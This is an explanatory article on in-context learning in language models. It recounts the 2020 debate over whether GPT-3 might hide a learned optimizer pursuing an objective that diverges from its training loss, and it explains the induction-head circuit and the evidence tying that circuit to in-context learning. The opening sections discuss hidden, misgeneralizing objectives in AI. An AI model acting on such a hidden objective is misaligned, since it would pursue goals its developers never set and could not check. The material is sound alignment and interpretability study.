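# Induction heads, in-context learning and the question of hidden agency in language models

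## Text predictors, learning from the prompt, and the suspicion of a hidden optimizer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Such a model often does better at a task when its prompt contains a few examples, even though its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2020 it set off an argument among people who work on AI safety about whether training had produced a second optimizer, with its own objective, inside a text predictor. A year later, researchers at the company Anthropic described the induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that what followed it then will follow again. Much of the later argument is about how much of in-context learning such circuits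 account for.

### How a language model makes a prediction

Developers train a model by running it over a large collection of text while an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next. The loss measures how poor a prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and its unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8 nats on every prediction.

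Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers that starts out as a code for the token there, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. One part of a layer works on every position separately. The other part, attention, consists of heads that select earlier positions and copy information from them. Layers run in order, so a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first, which is impossible in a one-layer network. This difference shows up in measured loss. Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of their fits for loss against computing power because the step from one layer to two put a conspicuous lump in the trend.

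One run of the network from input to prediction, with the weights fixed, is a forward pass. To write a longer text, a program picks a token from the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The amount of computation in a pass depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, so a hard question gets no more of it than an easy one. And in a standard transformer nothing carries over from one prediction to the next except the text itself. (In practice programs store intermediate results to save time, but the network could have recomputed all of them from the text.)

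### Two things that go by the name of in-context learning

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights in 96 layers. The paper used "in-context learning" to mean performing a task from the prompt, without any change to the weights. The prompt typically holds 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by one more case for the model to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The benefit of examples often grew with the size of the model. On a toy task, removing stray symbols from a word, each extra example also helped the larger models more.

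Brown and colleagues described training as an outer loop in which the model acquires a broad set of skills. In an inner loop, within a forward pass, the model uses those skills to "rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". They chose "or" deliberately, explaining in a footnote that their terms stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognizes one from training. In their discussion of limitations, they treat this as an open question with a spectrum of possible answers that may vary from task to task.

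In the other sense, which doesn't require a task, a model learns in context if it predicts the 500th token of a document better than the 50th. Kaplan and colleagues measured the average loss at each position in 1,024-token stretches of ordinary web text. The loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the position cut it by about the same proportion. The Anthropic researchers later based their measure on this sense of in-context learning.

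But a falling curve is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Let H_n be the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who knows the true statistics of the language and has seen the previous n tokens. In text with stable statistics, more context can never raise H_n. A model's average loss after n tokens is H_n plus a penalty for how far its probabilities are from the true ones. So even a perfect predictor with nothing inside it that we would call a learner has a loss that falls with position. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that H_n falls as a power law, and splits a model's total loss into the reductions from each additional token of context. The shape of the curve also depends on the kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss follows a power law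 plus a constant for language and video but not for images, where it is largest for the first pixels and near the center of the picture.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running memory, on the same text as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones. The data was the same for both, so the transformers must have been making better use of the information in it.

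A model can show in-context learning in one sense but not the other. When a surname recurs through a news story, the loss on later tokens falls even though there is no task to learn. Neat lists of worked examples are presumably rare in web text, so a model could get much better at using them while its average loss hardly changed.

### What would count as an optimizer

The definition at the center of the 2020 debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of the weights for ones with a low loss. A route planner that compares routes by length also qualifies. A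 bottle cap keeps water in reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did all the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, because they are produced by an optimization process but don't run one themselves.

However, gradient descent might find a network that runs a search of its own, because searching is a good way to get a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* for "below", as the opposite of *meta*), or more plainly, a learned optimizer. They warn that the term refers to the network itself, running a particular kind of algorithm, and not to a little agent inside it. Nobody specifies the objective of that inner search. Training keeps whatever objective gave good results on the training data, and that objective may not match the loss on other data. Their analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on genes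 but produced creatures with goals of their own, some of whom choose not to have children.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained why it focuses on a network's internals even though people worry about behavior. Suppose a developer trains a network on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit. The network might learn to head for exits or to head for green arrows, and its behavior in training would be the same either way. But in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, a network that had learned to head for exits would go to the exit, while one that had learned to head for arrows would go to the middle. Likewise, a network that searches and a network with a collection of good habits can produce the same outputs on everything the developer has checked, and then generalize quite differently.

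A text predictor seems an unlikely place to find a hidden agent. A language model outputs a list of probabilities, and the training loss compares that list with text that already exists, so the effects of a prediction don't change its loss. An agent, in contrast, selects its outputs for their effects. A predictor can describe agents, and even continue a scheming character's letter in a novel, without sharing the character's goals. Hubinger himself later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which calls predictive models the easiest inner alignment problem (matching a learned optimizer's objective to the loss) that its authors know of, because prediction is such a simple objective.

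A hidden optimizer would blur this distinction. The network would still output a list of probabilities that looked like a forecast, but it would find them by searching for what best met some criterion. That criterion would match accuracy on the training text but might not on other text. How bad that is depends on the criterion. A network that searches for the best explanation of its prompt, for example, would be little cause for concern. Whether any optimizer of this kind would be an agent is also disputed. The dispute is about what else it could pursue and whether its objective concerns the world at all.

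### The argument over GPT-3

The argument started from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives rewards. DeepMind researchers had trained a recurrent network (one with memory that lasts between steps) on many bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. With its weights frozen, the network could still handle a new set of machines, trying them out and then settling on the best one. The researchers described this as a second reinforcement learning algorithm that had emerged inside the first. Some readers on AI safety forums took the result as evidence that learned optimizers are common. One of them, Abram Demski, a researcher who writes on those forums, asked in an essay titled "Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control" why people were not saying the same of GPT-3, whose weights are also frozen and whose performance also improves as it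 is given more text.

To ask this precisely, Demski had to separate several meanings of "optimizer." An earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, had pointed out that the 2019 definition covers selection among candidates but excludes control. A thermostat, for example, steers a room's temperature toward a target without comparing possibilities. In Demski's vocabulary, which *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* later restated, a mesa-searcher runs an internal search, such as a planning algorithm. A mesa-controller steers effectively toward an objective by any means, including thermostat-like rules and memorized tricks. Mesa-learning occurs when a system trained to do a task learns how to learn, with or without search.

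The later essay also argues that search has no obvious boundary. Brute-force search blends into search with shortcuts, then into methods like Newton's that get close to an answer in a few steps, then into calculus, which gives the answer directly, then into decision trees, and finally into lookup tables. Demski holds that a searcher and a controller are equally worrying if they are equally effective. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that any highly competent policy would then count as a mesa-controller. Demski agreed that the definition needed narrowing to exclude systems that only answer the question in front of them.

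In the 2020 essay, Demski weighed four reasons for treating GPT-3 differently from the bandit player. One is that predicting text sounds harmless, while reinforcement learning sounds like pursuing goals. Demski called this "completely spurious", since you can't tell from the setting what kind of learner is inside.

Recurrence is a better reason, because the bandit player stores what it has learned in its memory and GPT-3 has no memory between tokens. But GPT-3 can rebuild whatever it needs from the text at every step, and Demski asked why the missing memory should matter if that works as well. Commenters disagreed about whether it does. One proposed a game in which a player picks a secret number, announces a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and must later reveal the number. A recurrent network can remember the number, but a transformer sees only the scrambled version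 in its history and cannot feasibly recover the number from it. The same commenter then conceded that a transformer could do as well if the random bits behind the choice were part of the input. Someone else made the more practical point, which seems right, that a recurrent network controls what goes into its memory, while other people can write GPT-3's history.

The next reason is that learning need not be optimizing, which Demski illustrated with weather. In a world that is usually sunny, where rain always lasts exactly two days, any decent predictor picks up that pattern in training, and nobody would call it a learner for expecting a second wet day. If rainy spells instead vary in length, so that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, the trained model gets better at predicting rain after seeing one rainy day, which looks faintly like learning from one example. If the chance of rain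 also rises with each wet day in the spell, more examples improve its performance. Finally, the rules themselves might drift, so that rain and sun sometimes alternate, sometimes come at random and sometimes follow a repeating pattern. A model that predicts well in that world has to work out from recent days which rules currently apply, and it begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. None of these steps obviously adds a model within the model.

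A textbook probability problem shows how simple a predictor in the middle of that range can be. Suppose each day has the same unknown chance of rain, and every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. After k wet days out of n, the best forecast of the chance of rain tomorrow is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no data that gives 1/2, and after eight wet days in ten it gives 3/4. The formula stays fixed and involves no search, yet its forecasts improve on average as the record grows. So improvement with frozen weights isn't enough to show that a model contains an optimizer in the 2019 sense. Demski's worry was about the far end of the range, where training may find one general method of adapting more easily than it can store every regularity separately.

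The last reason is that GPT-3 may not be learning tasks at all, only locating them. Demski drew here on *GPT-3*, a critical essay that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) wrote just after Brown and colleagues' paper came out. Brown and colleagues had given the model 50 solved sums before asking it for another. If GPT-3 had already picked up arithmetic from its training text, the examples should hardly matter. They would matter a great deal if it could handle any system of symbols, including fake arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else, but that would be astonishing in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that Brown and colleagues had it in mind. The blogger's best guess was that they separated "knowing how to do it" from "knowing we are doing it right now", with the prompt supplying only the second.

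Even that doesn't explain the 50 examples. nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth sum could rule out that the first forty-nine had not. Demski put the task-location view more firmly than its source did, as the likelier account of GPT-3's arithmetic. The view is persuasive for arithmetic but less so for invented words. Given a definition of the made-up noun "farduddle" (to do one is to jump up and down really fast), GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence with it, and by nostalgebraist's reading of the paper it succeeded at this kind of task in six tries out of six. The model could not have located "farduddle" among things it already knew, though it could have located the general practice of using a word after a definition. Six tries is also very few, and nostalgebraist complained that the paper had buried its most interesting result.

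The results on learning from more examples were mixed. In the plot for SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first example and then a nearly flat line. The steeper curves on the symbol-removal task looked more like progressive learning. The writer Gwern disagreed with nostalgebraist, arguing that GPT-3 had learned how to learn new tasks from a few examples and that this was what made it surprising. nostalgebraist later stood by the essay's central complaint, that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion, but admitted to having been too sure that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones.

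Demski thought the distinction between learning and locating was real but couldn't say where GPT-3 fell. Writing a Harry Potter parody in the style of another author draws on an enormous amount of prior knowledge, and GPT-3 could not have relearned how to do it in an alien language. But the parody was also a new task, and GPT-3 did it well after a minimal demonstration. One commenter doubted that there was a sharp boundary, and said the difference was more like that between warm and hot water than that between water and ice.

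Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the excitement over the bandit result was a mistake. A program that plays Pong uses the ball's position to decide how to move the paddle, and people don't describe this as the emergence of a learning algorithm. In a bandit problem, the relevant information is the past payouts, so the best policy has to depend on them, and a training method that works will find a policy close to the best one. The result was therefore what basic theory predicts and should not have changed anyone's mind. Shah also thought it provided about zero evidence that the weights encode a search, because the experiment, as Shah read it, tested only behavior.

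The person whose post had publicized the bandit work was not convinced. In a related OpenAI experiment, a network learned to find its way out of unfamiliar mazes, and the poster found it hard to imagine how it could do so without something one could fairly call searching. Hubinger took a position in between. He agreed with Shah that the bandit result revealed nothing about internal structure, but he and his co-authors had cited the same experiments as the closest existing research had come to a learned optimizer. Shah's argument is stronger under the 2019 definition. The maze example makes search more plausible, but a network that had only learned to follow walls could also get out of many mazes without searching.

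Demski conceded most of the objection and downgraded the bandit work from "significant" evidence to a small amount, but still argued that learning on the fly would be riskier. Training data tightly constrain what GPT-3 can do if it merely locates tasks, but much less if it learns on the fly, which leaves it more room to pursue the wrong thing competently. Demski saw no reason why larger models would stop moving in that direction, and Shah found that reasonable.

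Hubinger went further and said that language modeling, as a task, "ticks all of the boxes" for producing learned optimizers. The boxes are those of Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 work, and the main one is diversity. They offer a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total budget P of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of the budget on producing a network that does an amount x of optimizing for itself whenever it runs. The remainder goes into ready-made habits and has to stretch over all N situations, so each situation benefits by

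(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second does not, which favors networks that search. Pressure toward compact solutions also favors search, since a procedure for finding good answers can take less room than a list of them. Having humans in the data does too, since a network that models people who plan may reuse the same machinery for its own planning.

Web text meets the essay's conditions on the task because it is extremely varied, no model can memorize all of it, and people wrote it. GPT-3 meets the conditions on the network and the training method less well. Memory between steps favors learned optimizers, because a network that must finish its computation in one pass has little time to search. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve the network. As long as developers use vastly more computation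 to train a model than to run it, Hubinger and colleagues expected most of the optimizing to happen in training and to produce a network of well-tuned heuristics.

In the comments, one participant could not see how anything worth calling learning could happen in something as short as a single forward pass. Hubinger gave language modeling as an example, arguing that to predict what a person will write next, a model has to learn from the prompt what that person is trying to do. The participant agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense but denied that it requires an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

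People also disagreed about what a search inside a text predictor would be for. The obvious candidate is lookahead, in which the network considers several ways the passage might continue and uses them to pick the next token. A skeptic argued that the best possible next-token predictor gains nothing from lookahead, because its probabilities already reflect everything the text implies about what comes next, and that lookahead would take up many weights for little improvement. The reply was that real models are far from the best possible predictor, so training might still build lookahead to bring them closer. For example, GPT-3 could keep track of a plot but could not steer a story to a satisfying end, and fixing that would lower the loss.

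These arguments could not settle what GPT-3 was doing, because both sides were reasoning from its behavior and from what training ought to favor. Demski wrote in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that he had "no idea" whether the model searches internally. In 2021 Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked to Hubinger that researchers famously could not say much about how neural networks work internally, and Hubinger agreed.

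## How an induction head copies and completes a pattern

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic began to explain how language models work internally by studying models much smaller than GPT-3. They worked backward from a network's weights to the algorithm those weights carry out, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Their models had at most two layers and consisted only of attention heads, without the components that process each position separately. Those components hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, so leaving them out was a drastic simplification, but it let the group trace predictions back to particular heads.

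### The shared channel and the two halves of a head

Elhage and colleagues call the running list of numbers at each position the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel between layers. In their models the list typically had 768 numbers, and a single head worked with only 64 at a time. Two heads can therefore write in different directions of the same space without interfering with each other, and whatever a head adds stays available to later layers unless something subtracts it.

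A head has to settle where to look and what to write. For the first job, it multiplies the list at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the list at every position so far by another to get keys. The match between the query and a key is that position's score. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For the second job, the head uses two more matrices to transform the list at each position, averages the results according to the attention weights, and adds that average to the current position's list. If x_i is the list at position i and a_ij is the attention from position i to position j, then

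score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

output(i) = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j.

W_QK combines the query and key matrices, and W_OV combines the value and output matrices. They share no weights, so one can study them separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that the model runs twice, first to record every attention weight and then with those weights held fixed. In the second run, an attention-only model is a linear function of the tokens (ignoring a rescaling step), which makes it much easier to analyze.

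### What one layer can and can't do

The last step of a transformer turns the list at the current position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In a one-layer model, each half of a head can therefore be written as a table over tokens. The query-key table gives the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens, and the output-value table gives how much attending to each token changes each logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

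Together, the tables encode rules that link an earlier token, the current token and the next token, as in "keep … in mind". Because the tables are separate, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also found that, by its measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, raising the logit of whatever token they attended to. Copying helps a model adapt to its text, but a one-layer head copies a token only to places where training statistics make it plausible. Some heads came closer to induction with words that are split into tokens differently depending on whether a space precedes them. The name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph"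 without one, and a head that attends from "R" back to "Ralph" can predict "alph".

A first-layer head cannot perform induction in general. After A B C A, the repeated pattern calls for B, and after A C B A it calls for C. Leaving word order aside, the head compares the current A with the same tokens in both cases, so it gives them the same scores and makes the same prediction. B is the right prediction in the first sequence because it came just after A, but nothing at B's position contains that information yet.

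Heads can use position as well as content, so this argument is not quite a proof. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) give one in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They define the task as outputting, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. They then turn the task into a communication problem in which Alice has k bits and Bob wants one of them but can't tell Alice which. They build a sequence from Alice's bits, with "?" before the bit Bob wants, 0 before each of the others, and another "?" at the end. A network that solves the task must output the bit Bob wants at the final "?".

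In a one-layer network, though, Alice's tokens affect the last position only through one weighted average and one total weight per head. Alice could send Bob those numbers and he could finish the calculation. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, her message has to be at least k bits long. So the product of the number of heads, the length of the list and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. In a two-layer network, the number of heads and the length of the list can stay fixed, and the precision only needs to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

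The theorem describes growth only up to an unspecified constant. With 12 heads, 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision, the product is about 147,000, far more than the 2,048-token input limit of Elhage and colleagues' models. So the proof doesn't exclude induction in a one-layer model of that size, and the evidence that such models fail to learn it comes from training them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. One-layer models also failed in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a simplified benchmark for the same ability. A two-layer model began to succeed just as heads in its first layer started attending to the previous token and heads in its second layer started attending to the token after the match.

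### The circuit, step by step

In the sequence A B C A, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. It writes the copy in different directions from the position's own token, so the two stay distinct. Position 2 now contains "B, after A", position 3 "C, after B" and position 4 "A, after C".

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys come from the marks that the previous-token head left. The query matches the key at position 2, whose mark is A, so most of the attention goes there regardless of which token is at that position. The output-value half then reads that token, B, and raises its logit, and the mark doesn't affect what is copied.

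Elhage and colleagues call it composition when one head uses another head's output. In *Induction*, a tutorial on the circuit, Demidov and Goswami (2024) distinguish the forms of composition by which matrix reads the earlier head's output. An induction head relies on K-composition, in which the key matrix reads it. Q-composition, through the query matrix, also changes where a head attends, while V-composition, through the value matrix, changes what information it moves.

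The algebra is short. Let t_j be the token at position j, written as a list of zeros with a single 1, and let E be the matrix that turns tokens into their codes. If P is the output-value matrix of a perfect previous-token head, the list at position j after the first layer contains E t_j + P E t_(j−1). Putting this into the formula for the score, with the plain token code as the query, gives a term

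t_iᵀ M t_(j−1), where M = Eᵀ W_QK P E.

M compares the current token with the token before position j. If its diagonal entries are large and the rest are small, the score is high exactly where those two tokens are the same.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a single first-layer head supplied most of the information about which token came before each position, and several second-layer heads used it. When the current token had not appeared before, those second-layer heads attended to a special token at the start of the text and had almost no effect. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they helped predict the later pieces of names such as "Dursley" and "Potters", which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. The group later found a bug in the code behind one diagram. In the corrected version, the link to the previous-token head was as important as before,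 but two of the induction heads also used output from a head that attended to the last several tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and D, a match scores 5 and every other score is 0. The head's attention at the last A in A B C A is as follows.

| Position | Token | Mark (token before it) | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
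| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention to B is e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 148.4/151.4. Suppose also that copying adds 4 times the attention to a token's logit, and that nothing else in the model affects the prediction. B's logit is then 3.92. A gets 0.05 from its two positions, C gets 0.03 and D gets nothing. The softmax turns these into a probability of about 0.94 for B. If B comes next, the loss is 0.06 nats, compared with 1.39 for an even guess among four tokens.

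Lowering the match score to 2 reduces B's share of the attention to 0.71 and its probability to 0.79. Longer texts also reduce the share, because attention is spread over more positions. With 500 positions and one match, a score of 5 gives the right position only 23% of the attention, and restoring it to 98% takes a score of about 10.

The text may also contain several precedents. If A came before B twice and before C once, a head with no preference for recent positions gives B about twice as much attention as C. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) treats this proportional split as a limiting case for very large attention scores. At moderate scores, the same circuit produces smoothed estimates, which leave some probability for continuations that haven't appeared in the text. Older statistical language models used explicit formulas for this smoothing.

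### What positive eigenvalues say

In the worked example, the copying matrix raises the logit of each attended token by 4 times the attention it receives and leaves the other logits unchanged. A real head can't do this exactly, because it has to pass information about 50,000 possible tokens through 64 numbers. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of a head's matrix to tell whether it still mostly copies.

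An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the output-value table, a positive eigenvalue means some weighted group of tokens raises the logits of the same group. The group might be the spellings of one word, or as broad as all plurals. In the matching matrix M, positive eigenvalues mean the score rises when the current token and the token before position j are alike. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

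When Elhage and colleagues plotted how positive both sets of eigenvalues were for each head, all the induction heads fell in one extreme corner. They had chosen these heads for their strong composition with the previous-token head, so they considered whether the result was circular. But strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, and nothing in the selection favored heads that copy.

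However, positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. The matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so a positive total only shows that attending to a token raises its own logit on average. Heads in trained models can also copy imprecisely. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines a model that fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text rather than only at the end. In one of its induction heads, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit, but made it the highest in the vocabulary for only about one token in five.

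### A definition by behavior

Reading weights this way becomes much harder in larger models, especially once they include the components that the small ones left out. The follow-up study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), therefore defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must perform prefix matching, which means attending to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token or of the last few tokens. It must also copy, which means its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Real heads meet both conditions to varying degrees, so any cutoff is a matter of choice.

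Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, give a concrete version of the attention test. They feed a model 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and measure the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. The chance level is about 0.008, and they count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3.

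The test has to use random tokens because a head could pass on ordinary text without matching a repeated pattern. For example, a simple copying head might attend to "Potter" after "Harry" just because the two often appear together in training text. Such statistics don't help in a random sequence.

The definition allows more than one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses a version they call pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds a code for each position to the residual stream. On the sequence A B C A, a head in an earlier layer attends from position 4 to the first A and copies its position code, in effect the number 1. The induction head shifts that code forward by one and attends to position 2, where it finds B. In this version, the earlier head's output goes into the induction head's query rather than its key. Anthropic's models can't use this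 mechanism because they keep position codes out of the residual stream.

### An algorithm and not a stored table

Whichever mechanism a head uses, the rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads still attended to the right places. The heads could not have relied on stored statistics about which token tends to follow which, because the pairs were random. Olsson and colleagues describe the heads as carrying out a simple algorithm, although some may specialize in certain kinds of token. They also found heads that match similar rather than identical tokens, which affects how much of in-context learning the circuit could explain.

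Tests on random tokens can't rule out that the circuit depends on the model's learned token codes, because the model has learned codes for those tokens too. To test this, Fittschen and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on 100 million words of English. They then replaced its token codes, output layer and method of splitting text into tokens with new ones, and trained the resulting model on new English text. It still had a large advantage over a network with random weights. When they copied only the old model's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random network, that network got 79% of the advantage, measured after 30 million words. With six random heads in place of the circuit's six, it got 37%.

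They then wrote the circuit into a random network by hand, using a few measurements of the trained model's behavior on random tokens but none of its weights. After training on the same 30 million words, the hand-built network had a perplexity (e raised to the average loss) of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the network that started from the trained model and 88.4 for one that started from scratch. The advantage is temporary, because an ordinary network soon forms induction heads of its own. But the experiment is very direct evidence that the circuit is useful because of its procedure, since the hand-built version was built without any knowledge of English.

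### Checks by other researchers

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on their paper, and two of them reported replications. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that his team had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, often with just one previous-token head and one induction head. The team removed a head and measured how much the loss rose. They then put the head back with an idealized attention pattern and measured how much of that increase was reversed.

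Forcing the previous-token head to attend exactly one token back recovered 99% of the difference, so that part of the account was nearly complete. The team then made the induction head attend to the token after an exact match, or to the start of the text if there was no match. This recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore depended on details of its attention that neither rule captured.

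Redwood later published a stricter test, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, on a two-layer model with two induction heads. Scherlis's test had idealized attention patterns and changed nothing else. The new test replaced every input that the standard account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, the loss would hardly change, but the model kept only 35% of the benefit that the induction heads normally provide. The weakest part was the assumption that the query depends on the current token's code alone. When the researchers tested that assumption separately, the model kept 51% of the benefit. The result didn't surprise them, and some of the original paper's authors guessed it roughly correctly when asked.

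The researchers then looked for what the account had left out. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its code in a predictable way, which the induction heads use. Allowing for this brought the figure to 62%, and letting queries and keys draw on the last three tokens brought it to 76%. It reached 86% once they also allowed for first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. The induction heads still match and copy, but even in a tiny model they use several sources of information to find the match. Trained networks thus add to the two-head circuit, which is the simplest form of induction.

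In the other replication, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioral definition to public models. He found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and the similarly designed GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. In the largest GPT-2, one head in layer 21 attended from virtually every token in a repeated paragraph to the token that had followed it the first time. This kind of test can't show whether a head relies on marks from a previous-token head or on pointer arithmetic.

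Removing previous-token heads gives some indication that induction depends on them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this in three public models with a billion or more weights. In Pythia 1B, removing 8 of these heads cut accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 4.05% to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads did no harm. OLMo 1B showed the same pattern, though its accuracy started at only 1%. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.3%, so that result is less clear.

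## The phase change in training and the case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning in models whose weights nobody could read in full. They hypothesized that induction heads, or heads that work similarly, produce most of it in transformers of every size. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and compared their approach to studying part of a brain by watching it develop and by examining patients with injuries to it.

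They analyzed 34 models. The small ones have one to six layers and come in two versions, one with only attention heads and one that also has MLPs, which process each position separately. The group trained these on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each during training. The full-scale models all have MLPs and range from 13 million weights in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40, but they have only 14 or 15 snapshots each. For every snapshot, the group computed the in-context learning score, which is the average loss at the 500th token minus that at the 50th, on the same 10,000 stretches of text. The score is negative when later tokens are easier to predict, so people usually quote the size of the drop.

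### A sudden change early in training

At first the drop is less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it grows to about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. (For the small models, the group elsewhere dates the change to between 1 and 3 billion tokens.) A drop of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.15 nats the ratio is less than 1.2.

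Induction heads form in the same window. On the random-text test for induction heads, some heads' scores rose sharply just as the drop grew. The training loss also has a visible bump there, where it briefly falls more steeply than before or after. Olsson and colleagues named this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The bump suggests a widespread change, since the loss averages over so many tokens that a new skill like arithmetic would be invisible in it. One-layer models form no induction heads, have no bump in their loss curve, and never do much in-context learning.

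The researchers compared losses on single tokens before and after the phase change. One of their texts was the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. "The Dursleys" appears several times, and its last token, "leys", became much easier to predict. The first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The second result is better evidence that the model had started copying earlier text, since a general improvement in English would give it no reason to get worse at "Potter". The researchers cautioned that the passage was an anecdote.

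They also treated each snapshot's losses on the same 10,000 tokens as a point in space, and plotted each model's path through training along the two directions in which the points varied most. The path of every model with more than one layer turned sharply during the phase change.

More than 75% of the final in-context learning appears in this window, but the timing alone doesn't show that induction heads produce that share. The group checked whether changes in the training schedule could explain the phase change. In the small models, a reduction in weight decay (a pressure toward small weights) came too late to matter, but the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the early part of the change. Small models trained only on books went through the same phase change. Apart from that test, all models trained on a given dataset saw the same tokens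 in the same order, and the group trained each model only once, so the models' agreement is weaker evidence than 34 independent experiments would be.

It is harder to rule out a common cause of both induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. The phase change might be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one result of that ability, and other mechanisms that form at the same time could account for much of the improvement. The timing is also less certain for the full-scale models, because 15 snapshots are too few to show whether the two changes coincide.

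### A score that doesn't grow with the model

After the phase change, the drop is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model, and it changes little as training continues. This surprised Olsson and colleagues, who also measured from other positions in the text and still found little difference between models.

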